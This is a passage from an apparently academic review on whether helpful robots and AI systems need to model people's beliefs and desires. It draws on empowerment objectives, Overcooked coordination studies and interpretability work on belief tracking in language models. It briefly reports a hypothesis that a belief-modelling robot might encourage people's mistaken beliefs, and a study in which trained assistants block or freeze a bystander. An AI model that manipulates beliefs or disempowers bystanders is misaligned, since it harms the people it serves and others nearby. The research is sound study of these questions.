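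Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a similar result for the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens afterwards. This information stays the same if the outcomes are rearranged among the goals, even if nobody then gets what they want. In their example, it is 0.9 bits both when people reach their goal 90% of the time and when they never do.

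A defender of empowerment could reply that Ana will notice where she is and press the other button next time. This is a good reply when mistakes are obvious and do little harm, but it doesn't help the customer who never finds out that her soup contained ham, or someone who has only one chance to choose.

### Counting the goals people could reach

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes a measure that would detect the swapped wires. The robot considers many goals a person might have and estimates the probability that the person would reach each one if they tried. It raises each probability to a power greater than 1, which favours reliable success, then adds the results and takes the logarithm. If we ignore delays and consider only the two rooms, Ana has log₂ 2 = 1 bit when she knows what the buttons do. If the robot knows she is wrong about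 them, it gives both goals a probability of 0. Telling her about the wires brings her back to 1 bit.

This robot never infers which room Ana wants, but it has to predict what she would do for each room she might want, and that depends on what she believes. Heitzig and Potham's method therefore requires a model of how people act given their goals, and this model can include their beliefs and the mistakes they tend to make. A black-box model could make these predictions, but only if it accounted for what Ana had seen.

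The same model also limits how many options the robot offers, because people choose less reliably from a long menu. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula, with the exponent they favour, gives a best number of about six, whereas maximising the original measure of empowerment would mean offering as many as possible. Their robot would also ask people to confirm some orders before carrying them out. In one example, where people make a mistake 10% of the time and delays matter little, it asks once.

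But a robot that models beliefs can also exploit them. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise, without a formal analysis, that if people would achieve more of their goals by being wrong about how others will behave, the robot might encourage the error. They derive the menu size and the request for confirmation from simple theoretical cases and have tested none of these behaviours with people.

### Who loses control?

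A robot that opens a door for Ana may have to block someone else's way. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using small simulated grids that contain an assistant, the user it serves and a bystander. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals, and boxes can get in their way. The assistant learns to maximise the user's effective empowerment, and its reward does not include the bystander's.

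Yang and colleagues count the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and also trained assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped achieve it. The table shows how often each kind of assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
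|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The rates ranged from 27% to 96%, but the highest rate for an assistant that maximised empowerment was 56%. The difference between the two kinds of assistant was statistically significant only when the assistants could move any box.

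Some assistants harmed the bystander by stopping on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's plans. Empowerment was calculated as if the bystander moved at random, so freezing the bystander offered less benefit.

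These results are a problem for empowerment as a complete account of helping, but they don't favour modelling the user's mind. The assistants that inferred the user's goal did at least as much damage, because they too ignored what happened to anyone else. The figures measure only how often bystanders lost control, not how much they lost.

Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But users reached fewer of their own goals. The sum also gave both people equal weight, and we can't tell from the measure of empowerment whether that is right. If Ana wants to get past a box to reach her medicine and her flatmate wants it left there to prop up a bookshelf, the assistant can't decide what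 to do just by counting the places each of them can reach.

### Rooms nobody wants

An assistant may choose the wrong way to help even when only one person is involved. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an assistant that can either let someone reach any of four goals or give them a board of seven useless switches. With the board, the person can flip one switch or do nothing at each of three steps, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories, or 9 bits. Letting the person reach the goals allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, because they can reach one of four goals at one of three times or do nothing. An assistant that maximises the original measure of empowerment will therefore choose the switches.

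Effective empowerment avoids this mistake if the person ignores the switches, because it counts only the influence they use. But it doesn't measure how much they value what they use. Suppose the robot has time to unlock only one of two doors. One leads to the kitchen and the bathroom, and the other to four storerooms. If Ana would use each room behind the unlocked door equally often, the storerooms give her 2 bits, while the kitchen and bathroom give her 1. She may still care far more about having lunch than about which box of old clothes she looks through.

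People also choose to give up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can then go to fewer places on holiday. The couple would not want an assistant to discourage them from having a child just to preserve their travel options.

A robot that only maximises empowerment hasn't learned what Ana values, so its success would show that some kinds of help don't require value learning, not that value learning can work without models of mental states. Such help is useful when a robot meets a stranger or has conflicting evidence about what someone wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) recommends empowerment for these cases, and the less sure the system is of people's preferences, the more it should keep their options open. But the paper says the system must also model how its actions change people's beliefs and preferences, because people can lose options by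 no longer considering them.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar compromise. The robot would start by giving all of a person's possible goals equal weight, then favor those the evidence supports. It could open the door for a stranger and, once it had learned more about Ana, choose the kitchen over the storerooms. But to set those weights, it would have to infer what she wants from what she does, which again requires some assumption about how the two are connected.

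## Do robots cooperate better when they model people's minds?

If modelling what people want saves data and carries over to new situations, a robot with such a model should need less practice and cope better with change. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) tested this prediction about human–robot interaction (HRI) in a driving simulation, with a program playing the human.

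### Pulling out in front of another driver

A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. Another car is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot can wait for this car to pass before moving left, or pull out at once, and the other driver will slow down to make room. Pulling out at once earns more reward because the robot gets ahead faster, but it makes sense only if the robot expects the driver to react.

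The simulated driver planned a few steps ahead, trying to make progress while staying in its lane, keeping its distance from other cars and avoiding sharp manoeuvres. The reward-based method correctly assumed that the driver was weighing up exactly these things, so it only had to learn the weights, which it did using inverse reinforcement learning. The black-box method trained a neural network to predict the driver's movements from what both cars had been doing and what the robot planned to do. The model-free method made no predictions about the driver and learned by trial and error which actions earned reward.

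| Method | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based model | Driver near a car moving at constant speed | Pulled out in front from the start, then improved |
| Black-box model | The same | Waited, and did not improve |
| Black-box model | The robot's own drives | Waited, and did not improve |
| Black-box model | The robot's own drives and those of an ideal robot | Caught up after about ten times as much data |
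| No model | The robot's own drives | Did worse, with far more data still |

Both kinds of model were first trained on data about the driver alone on the road. The black-box model learned from this how the driver steers and accelerates, but not how the driver reacts to a robot, so the robot using it waited for the driver to pass. Data from the robot's own drives did not correct this, because a robot that always waits never records a driver making room. The model improved only with data from an ideal robot that already had an accurate model of the driver. A real robot would not have such data, though recordings of people merging in front of one another might work instead.

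The reward-based model included a desire to avoid collisions. A driver with that desire will brake when a car pulls out ahead, so the robot could predict this reaction without having seen it. This was partly luck, because the data about the driver alone happened to leave some weight on avoiding collisions. Swamy and colleagues note that with a different starting point, and data in which the driver never reacted to the robot, the reward-based robot would have waited too.

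The comparison also put the model-free method at a disadvantage, because it ran with default settings and, unlike the others, had no information about how the cars would respond to their controls. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a task where the driver's reaction matters. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind a driver to make them change lanes. Random predictions worked as well as accurate ones, because most wrong predictions also had the driver moving out of the way.

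### Two mistakes that cancel out

No theory fits real people exactly, so Swamy and colleagues changed the driver in eight ways that the reward-based model did not account for. One driver had blind spots, one planned only a single step ahead, one panicked and stopped when a car came close behind, and one tried to stay in front of robot cars. The reward-based model still did better when data were scarce. With more data, the black-box model matched it in most cases but never outperformed it.

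This is surprising, because a flexible model with enough data ought to predict a driver better than a theory that is wrong about them. The explanation is that the robot planned only a few steps ahead. Suppose that pulling out in front of the aggressive driver loses the robot 3 points over those steps and gains it 10 points later. A robot with an accurate model expects only the loss, so it waits. The reward-based model wrongly predicts that the driver will slow down, so the robot expects no loss, pulls out, and ends up 7 points ahead. A robot with an accurate model could also have pulled out if it had planned far enough ahead to count the later gain. In another task, short planning and wrong predictions might make each other worse, and the researchers expect black-box models to win on average once they have enough data.

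They also trained models on the original driver and tested them on the changed ones. The reward-based model generally transferred better. Some of the changed drivers were slower, which made it easier to pull out in front of them. The reward-based robot kept pulling out, while the black-box model predicted badly because it had seen nobody drive like that. With two drivers who behaved much like the original, both models still performed well.

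The "theory of mind" in this experiment consisted of a reward and a planner, with no variable for beliefs. It even assumed that the driver knew what the robot was about to do. The driver with blind spots comes closest to having a false belief, since it may plan as if a lane were empty when the robot is in it. The reward-based robot did better than the black-box one with this driver too, but the comparison did not include a robot that kept track of what the driver could see.

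### Cooking with strangers

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested with real people whether an agent needs any model of them. They created the simplified version of Overcooked that many later studies use. In it, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points, while trying not to get in each other's way.

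Developers often train game-playing programs through self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This is fairly safe in competitive games, where an opponent who plays worse than expected makes winning easier. In a cooperative game, a partner who does something unexpected can make both players lose points. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the person filled the other one. In another, they would only go round the counter in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

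Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a network to imitate the players. They then trained an agent to cook with this black-box model. Sixty people each played with one type of agent in five kitchens. Teams with the agent trained alongside the imitation model scored significantly higher than teams with agents that had practised only with themselves or with a population of other agents. They scored higher in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two.

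Using an inaccurate model of people can be worse than using none. The agent did less well where the imitation didn't closely match real people. In simulations, a planner that relied on the imitation could also get stuck in loops when its partner behaved slightly differently from the imitation, and then did much worse than a planner that assumed a perfect partner.

The researchers considered whether their main result might have come from the imitation's erratic behavior, which prepared the agent for more situations, rather than its resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might manage without human data. Later experiments tested both kinds of variety, in behavior and in kitchens.

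### Artificial practice partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained 32 agents through self-play from different random starting points, so that each could develop its own habits. They kept three versions of each agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. Then they trained one more agent to cook with all 96.

When 114 people played with the different agents, teams delivered significantly more soup with the agent trained alongside varied artificial partners than with one trained alongside an imitation of people. People also preferred the first agent, but that result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). However, the imitation was trained on little data, because the researchers recorded only five games per kitchen and used half the data to build a second imitation for testing. Varied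 artificial partners can therefore replace a model of people built from little data, but the study does not show whether they would beat a good one.

The less skilled partners were essential, apparently because an agent that practises only with experts doesn't learn to work with unskilled partners. In tests with the second imitation, the agent's team averaged 10.6 deliveries, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had practised only with experts. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

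*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a later study with 25 people, trained an agent with practice partners that had deliberately different habits. It reports that in one kitchen, average scores were higher with this agent than with an expert human partner, and the difference was again narrowly significant. None of these agents had a built-in representation of what its partner wanted or believed.

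### Practising in many kitchens

Agents trained in one kitchen are of little use in another. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) therefore went back to self-play, where an agent practises only with itself, but varied the kitchen using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ layouts.

Eighty people then played with the agent trained in many kitchens, each in one of two kitchens it had never seen. It scored significantly higher than an agent trained with varied partners in those two kitchens. It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained in them and includes a network that predicts the partner's next actions. But people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and they collided with it less often than with E3T. They rated a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen significantly above E3T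 overall. Getting out of people's way takes time, and adapting to someone who plays badly can lower the score, which may explain why people liked an agent that earned them fewer points.

The researchers also tested the agents in 100 new kitchens with unfamiliar artificial partners. E3T and the agent trained with varied partners in one kitchen both scored 0 in all of them. Jha and colleagues suggest that such agents learn sequences of movements that work in a particular kitchen, whereas an agent that practises in many kitchens has to learn how to make and deliver soup. E3T's predictions about its partner did not help when it could not do its own part of the job. In this case, varied practice led to transfer without any assumption that people have goals.

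The agent may still have needed some representation of its partner. It had a memory of the game so far, and Jha and colleagues found that versions without one failed to learn. Memory could help an agent work out what sort of cook it is playing with, though it might just help the agent keep track of the task.

### Adding predictions about the partner

When Jha and colleagues first tried E3T's method, which predicts the partner's actions, with practice in many kitchens, the average score in the five standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that the random behaviour of E3T's practice partners made learning too difficult, and that a larger network and longer training might help.

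Zhang, Liang and colleagues got better results in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They trained a set of partners in many kitchens, then trained another agent to cook with them, also in many kitchens. During training, this agent also had to predict the next state of the game. Because the next state depends partly on what the partner does, the agent had to learn to anticipate its partner.

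Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in kitchens it had not seen in training. They scored highest with this agent and rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. One of the agents it beat had earned extra reward for identifying its partner. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered this agent's scores with unfamiliar artificial partners. That test did not involve people, so it is less clear how much of the agent's success with people came from prediction and how much came from more varied practice.

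In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two sets of readable if-then rules. One set predicts what the partner will do, and the other uses this prediction to choose the agent's action. After each round of practice, the language model reads an account of what went wrong and rewrites the faulty rules. With artificial partners, the agent earned the highest average reward in eight of ten tests, which covered five kitchens from both starting positions. In one of the other two tests, it averaged 36 points, while an older method averaged 61.

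The rules let people see why the agent expected its partner to fetch an onion, and correct the prediction if it was wrong. But the rules predict only what the partner will do next, and they can do that without a separate record of what the partner wants and believes.

The agent in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) comes closer to explicit mindreading because it estimates how deeply its partner reasons about other minds. A zero-order partner does not reason about other minds, a first-order partner treats others as zero-order, and so on. The agent did better than the alternatives with two standard artificial partners in Overcooked. It mostly treated both as zero-order, giving that possibility between 55% and 93% of the weight on average, so deeper mindreading was rarely needed, at least with these partners.

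### Joined by an elastic band

People who carry a table together can feel each other's movements as well as see them. *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements* (Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues, 2017) examines what people learn from feeling a partner's movements. Two people each held the handle of a robotic device and tried to keep a cursor on a randomly moving target. They could see the target and their own cursor, but not their partner's. In half of the trials, a simulated elastic band connected their hands.

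Both people followed the target more accurately when the band connected them, even if their partner was worse at the task. The researchers compared this result with four models of what each person might be doing.

| What each person follows | Effect on the better partner | Effect on the worse partner |
|---|---|---|
| The target, ignoring what the band reveals | No improvement | Improvement |
| The partner's hand when it is nearer the target, otherwise the target | Decline | Decline |
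| A weighted average of the target and the partner's hand | Decline | Decline |
| A weighted average of the target and where the partner is aiming | Improvement | Improvement |

Only the last model fits the finding that both people improved. It also explains how a worse partner can help. Suppose Ben and Mia each judge the target's position with random error, with a variance of 1 for Ben and 4 for Mia. If Ben weights his own judgement at 80% and hers at 20%, the variance falls to 0.8, so he does better than he would alone.

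To do this, Ben has to know where Mia is aiming, but he can tell only where her hand is from the band. In the model, he works out her aim from her movements by using his own understanding of the task, much as simulation theorists would expect. Takagi and colleagues call this aim her goal, but it is also where she thinks the target is, because both of them are following the same target. The task therefore can't distinguish a representation of her goal from a representation of her belief.

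Interactionists can also claim some support from this experiment, because the information comes from the interaction itself. *Small forces that differ with prior motor experience can communicate movement goals* reports that untrained people who cannot see or hear each other can convey what to do and when through small forces. In *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics*, a stiffer band helped the worse partner more but made the better partner work harder. Takagi, Hirashima and colleagues (2019) found in *Individuals physically interacting in a group rapidly coordinate their movement* that skilled people still followed the target accurately in groups of up to four. But in the model that best explains the original result, each person estimates something about the other's mind, so interaction and mindreading seem to work together here.

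Takagi and colleagues then built a robot partner based on their model and tested it with 12 people. One version of the robot was more accurate than the average person, one was about as accurate, and one was less accurate. People improved with all three versions by about as much as they did with human partners. After practising with the robot, they were also more accurate on their own than people who had spent the same time practising alone.

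This shows that a robot that estimates its partner's goal can help, but not that the estimate is necessary. The people were presumably estimating the robot's goal too, which could account for some of their improvement. To find out how much the robot's estimate contributed, researchers would need to compare this robot with one that followed the target and ignored its partner. The first model in the table suggests that such a robot could help a less accurate person simply by pulling them towards the target. A robot that guides a patient's arm along a known path may therefore not need to estimate where the patient is trying to go.

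### When practice can replace a model

In Overcooked, agents can practise almost without limit, and their designers tell them what counts as success. Under these conditions, varied practice has worked at least as well as the early models of people, and predicting what the partner will do seems to help further, at least with artificial partners. But Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps. At the speed people played, the 32 practice partners and the final agent would together have needed about 200 years of continuous play.

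A household robot cannot practise with Ana for that long, and nobody has an accurate simulation of her. It may also have to predict her reaction to something it has never done before, such as moving her medicine to a safer shelf. This is more like the merging task, where a model of what the driver wanted gave the robot a useful prediction before it had tried anything. A reward-based model is most likely to be useful in such cases, though the evidence comes from simulated drivers whose desires the researchers had largely described to the robot in advance.

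Practice also prepares an agent only for the kinds of partner it has met. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a kitchen where players can make onion or tomato soup, and a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained with varied partners still added onions, which made the soup worthless. All its practice partners had been trained to earn points, so it had never met one with tastes of its own. The paper recommends training agents with partners who have different preferences. An agent could then learn to respond to those preferences without a built-in variable for them, but its designers would have to think of the preferences first.

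These experiments also don't test whether an agent can help someone who is mistaken about the situation. In standard Overcooked, both players can see the whole kitchen, so neither is likely to have a false belief about what is in the pot. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the standard game is an inadequate test of cooperation with new partners, and introduces kitchens where players may see only the squares next to them. A player there might carry an onion to a pot that their partner has already filled. An agent that tracked what the player had seen could meet them on the way with a dish.

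## Do trained systems come to represent minds without being told to?

The Overcooked agents had no built-in variables for what their partners wanted or believed, but some of them may have learned representations that served the same purpose. We can't tell from their scores whether they did. To find out, researchers need to test a system on people or agents who are mistaken, and preferably examine its internal representations as well.

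### A network that watches other agents

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict what simulated agents would do in small grid mazes. One part of the network compresses an agent's behaviour in earlier mazes into a short list of numbers, meant to capture the agent's character. Another part does the same for its behaviour so far in the current maze, and this list is meant to capture its state of mind. A third part uses both lists and the maze's layout to predict the agent's next move and which object it will take. The network is trained only to improve its predictions, and nothing in the training specifies what the numbers should mean.

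ToMnet learned agents' preferences without a reward function. Each agent strongly preferred one of four objects, and when the researchers limited the character list to two numbers, agents with the same favourite had similar numbers. In another experiment, the network sorted agents without memory into those that followed the wall on their right and those that followed the wall on their left, a division the researchers had not known about.

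For the false-belief test, the agents could see only the five-by-five block of squares around them. They had to step on a star before taking their favourite object, and in one case out of ten the objects swapped places when they stepped on it. An agent too far away to see the swap went back to where it had last seen the object. ToMnet, which saw the whole maze, learned from 40 agents and then made predictions about 40 others. It predicted that agents would change course after a nearby swap and would mostly carry on after a distant one. When the agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet estimated each agent's range from that agent's past behaviour. The pattern was much the same even when ToMnet had seen no swaps in training.

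A cruder rule explains some of this. If ToMnet had learned only that distant things hardly affect an agent's next move, it would also predict that distant swaps make little difference. The rule would fit another finding too: the predicted effect of a swap faded gradually with distance, with no sharp edge where the agent's view ended. But a rule about distance can't predict which way the agent will turn. To predict that, the network has to keep track of where the agent saw its favourite object, which is close to the registrations that Apperly and Butterfill attribute to infants. Rabinowitz and colleagues inferred this from ToMnet's predictions. To show that the state-of-mind list is a learned representation of belief, someone would also have to alter the list and see whether the predictions change to match.

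ToMnet also could not output what an agent believed until Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it to predict labels in which the agents stated where they thought each object was. They doubt that this would scale, because people rarely supply such labels and nobody can list everything a person has beliefs about.

### Putting the labels back

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, combined learning with built-in variables. Their simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or study. Every place is open, but a walker may wrongly think that up to five are closed. The network takes as input a walker's earlier trips and part of the present one, and predicts the destination. Before making this prediction, it must estimate 24 numbers for how much the walker likes each place and 24 for whether the walker thinks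 it is open. The researchers supplied the correct numbers during training. The last step of the network receives only these 48 numbers and a summary of the present trip.

A control network had the same labels, but its last step could use everything the network had computed about the earlier trips. The table shows how often each network, given the whole route, identified the right destination for walkers with combinations of false beliefs that never occurred in training.

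| Network | Familiar walkers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| No labels for beliefs or desires | 41% | 42% |
| Labels, but the last step sees everything | 44% | 45% |
| Labels, and the last step sees only the 48 numbers and the trip | 52% | 56% |

This apparent gain from structure did not hold in every test. Across five training runs of each labelled network, the control averaged 25% and the structured network 20% on familiar combinations of beliefs. With more false beliefs in the simulation, both were at about 30%.

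A more dependable gain is that people can edit the numbers. Replacing a walker's desires with a liking for one kind of place raised the predicted probability of places of that kind by about 34 percentage points. Editing beliefs had much less effect. Marking the walker's actual destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones, and removing the belief numbers changed accuracy by less than a point. Only 76% of the belief numbers were right. Calling every place open would have been right about 86% of the time, though it would never have detected a false belief.

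So a system can have a labelled variable for belief without relying on it. In this simulation, false beliefs were rare and the walker's route usually revealed the destination, so training put little pressure on the network to base its predictions on beliefs. When Doering and colleagues made false beliefs more common, the network relied more on the belief numbers.

### Reading a language model's activity

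Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, and the people in texts often have false beliefs. A model that kept track of these beliefs would predict better. To test whether models do this, researchers look at attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring information forward from earlier words. They train a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of one head's activity, to detect whether a character holds a given belief.

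Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story was followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". The activations of many attention heads predicted whether the statement was true. Most heads carried no information about whether Noor believed it, but the activations of a group in the middle layers predicted this with over 80% accuracy.

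The researchers then pushed the activity of the most informative heads in various directions while the model answered questions about what characters believed.

| Push | Character is right | Character is mistaken | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "this is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
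| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The third row shows why decoding a belief is not enough to establish that the model uses it. The probe could read Noor's belief from these heads, but shifting their activations along the direction it found barely changed the answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong signal about what is true drowned out the signal about the character. It is also possible that the model never used the information in that form.

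The last row is better evidence, because this push nearly doubled the share of stories where the model got both versions right. But in a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised accuracy on mistaken characters from 47% to 74% and lowered it on characters who were right from 73% to 63%. The share of stories with both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. That looks more like a general bias towards the outdated answer than a better grasp of what each character knows.

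### Tracing how a model finds the answer

Changing a model's activations can show that an internal state matters, but not what it does. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) swapped internal states between stories to work out the steps a model uses to track beliefs. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model (Llama-3-70B) has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. In the other, Carla goes first and fills her cup with tea.

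The researchers took the model's internal state from just before its answer in the tea story and copied it into the coffee story. When they copied it from a late layer, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases, so the state at that layer contained the drink itself. When they copied it from somewhat earlier layers, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The state at those layers must have represented something like "the drink that came first", which in the coffee story was beer. Other swaps showed that the model tags characters and objects by order of appearance, stores the tags alongside the drinks, and matches them up when it reaches the question. Prakash and colleagues call this looking back.

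Matching Carla and her cup to her drink doesn't require any understanding of belief. Belief becomes relevant when the story adds whether Bob can see what Carla does. If he can't, the correct answer about what he thinks is in her cup is "unknown". The researchers took the model's internal state for a sentence saying that Bob can see Carla and used it to replace the state for the sentence saying that he can't. The model then named the drink. So the model turns the sentence into a state that controls what it attributes to Bob.

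These cases were easy because the stories included explicit statements of who could see whom, the experiments used only stories about which the model already answered correctly, and Bob lacked information but did not hold a false belief. However, the researchers report that the mechanism extends to the set of stories that includes Noor's, where characters have false beliefs.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied a case where belief and reality conflict, in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. The model stores the colour without marking whether it is what Anna believes or what is true. They fitted an intervention on the stored colour to questions about belief, and it worked 89–95% as well on questions about reality. A separate state, which forms when the question arrives, selects whether the model reads out the believed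 colour or the real one. On a related task, where the model had to infer a belief from what a character could see, three models with about 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) failed and three with 7 billion succeeded, though nobody had designed the larger ones to do this. *Mechanist* (2026) likewise reports that the attention heads responsible for reasoning about beliefs emerge gradually during pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text.

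### Beliefs, photographs and Python

A system might do all this without anything devoted to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland compared three kinds of question. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, the truck moves to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice will look for it. In the second, a photographer takes a picture before the truck moves, and the model has to say what the picture shows. The third uses Python code in which one variable is either a copy of another, which keeps its old value when the original changes, or a second name for it, which changes too.

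In Qwen2.5-14B, largely the same attention heads responded to whether a belief, a photograph or a copied Python variable was out of date. The researchers measured the average change in the activity of 22 of these heads for each kind of question, then added that change while the model answered questions about Alice. The change from the photograph questions shifted the model's preference between the two locations by 23.2 units, compared with 20.9 for the belief questions and 15.6 for the Python questions. The sharing was less complete when the model answered Python questions, where the changes from the belief and photograph questions had under 40% of the effect of the change from the Python questions.

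People seem to differ from trained systems here. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to photographs with the same content. They also point out that their method could have missed circuits that deal only with beliefs.

The model does something close to Gordon's version of simulation, which leaves out the facts a mistaken person doesn't know. The state changes with what Alice has seen, and the answer depends on it, which meets most of the requirements for a learned representation. One might still conclude that the model represents only outdated records, not beliefs, because the same mechanism also handles photographs. For a robot helping Ana, that would not matter as long as the mechanism worked.

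But a household robot has to do more than these tests require, because it must remember whose record is out of date. Sahin and colleagues have not yet tested two characters with different beliefs, or whether the same heads help to infer desires. Unlike an out-of-date photograph, Ana will act on her belief, and how she acts will also depend on what she wants.

### What any general agent has to learn

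These studies show what particular systems happened to learn. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents of a certain kind must learn something. They consider an agent that can take on goals with up to n steps in sequence, such as getting a key and then opening a door. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then estimate the probability P of each outcome of each action, with an error of at most

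√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an outcome has a probability of 50% and an agent handles goals of up to 101 steps at least half as well as the best possible agent, the error is at most 10 percentage points.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot will press an unreliable lift button 100 times. It must choose in advance whether to aim for the lift to come at most 70 times or more than 70 times. A competent robot will choose the second goal only if the lift comes on more than about 70% of presses. An observer can repeat the offer with other thresholds to estimate the probability that the robot's choices imply.

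An agent that optimizes only for immediate outcomes needs no such model. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent, which acts optimally whatever the probabilities are. They also stress that they have shown that the model can be recovered from an agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the best response to every situation would satisfy the theorem as well as a network that simulates the future. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent's choices contain information about the world, but not that the agent has a learned representation of the kind Prakash and Steele tested for.

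This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the observer knows the goal and infers the agent's model of the world. If someone acts competently given their own beliefs, even false ones, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. In principle, an observer could learn what Ana thinks her kettle does, but only by setting her a long series of goals and watching what she chooses.

### From the world to the people in it

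The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. Nobody can observe Ana's beliefs, so the theorem doesn't show that a general agent must model people's minds, even though people are part of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. Even then, an agent needs to know about a hidden fact only if its goals depend on that fact.

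Suppose a robot's goal is for Ana to have coffee by eight, and it has time either to tell her about the new packet in the cellar or to fill the kettle. If she doesn't know about the packet, telling her gives a 90% chance of success and filling the kettle gives 20%. If she does know, telling her gives 60% and filling the kettle gives 90%. A robot that always tells her succeeds at least two-thirds as often as the best possible robot, whatever she knows. If its designers want it to succeed at least half as often as the best, it can ignore her beliefs. If they want at least 80% as often, it has to act differently in the two cases, so something in it must vary with what she knows. A robot whose only job is to keep the shelves tidy may never need to distinguish the two cases.

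A system therefore has to carry information about people's beliefs only to the extent that ignoring them would reduce its performance by more than its designers tolerate. That explains why the belief numbers mattered so little for the simulated pedestrians. The information can also be quite limited. In the coffee example, recording whether Ana saw the packet arrive would be enough.

The theorem also does not explain how a machine could find out what people want, because it assumes someone gives the agent its goals. A robot whose goal was to sell Ana as much coffee as possible would have just as much reason to keep track of what she believes.

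### Saying and doing

A system can also represent a belief and fail to act on it. Riemer and colleagues (2025) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to say what others think or will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to it. In rock, paper, scissors, a player with only the literal kind might correctly predict that its opponent will play rock and still not play paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that models with literal theory of mind do not always use it in their behaviour. It also reports that a model's representation of someone else's belief can change with irrelevant details of wording, while its representation of what is true stays fairly stable.

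Older models had trouble even predicting what a character would do from what the character believed. In results that Zhu and colleagues list, GPT-4 correctly said what a mistaken character believed 98% of the time and what the character would do next 81% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 69% and 19%. With only two possible answers, 19% is much worse than chance, and GPT-3.5 mostly predicted that characters would act on facts they did not know.

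Those models are far behind today's, and there is little evidence about current ones. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark based on Decrypto, a game in which players exchange hints and have to consider what their teammates and opponents know. The language models tested did worse than people and worse than simple programs that only compare word meanings, though newer models may do better.

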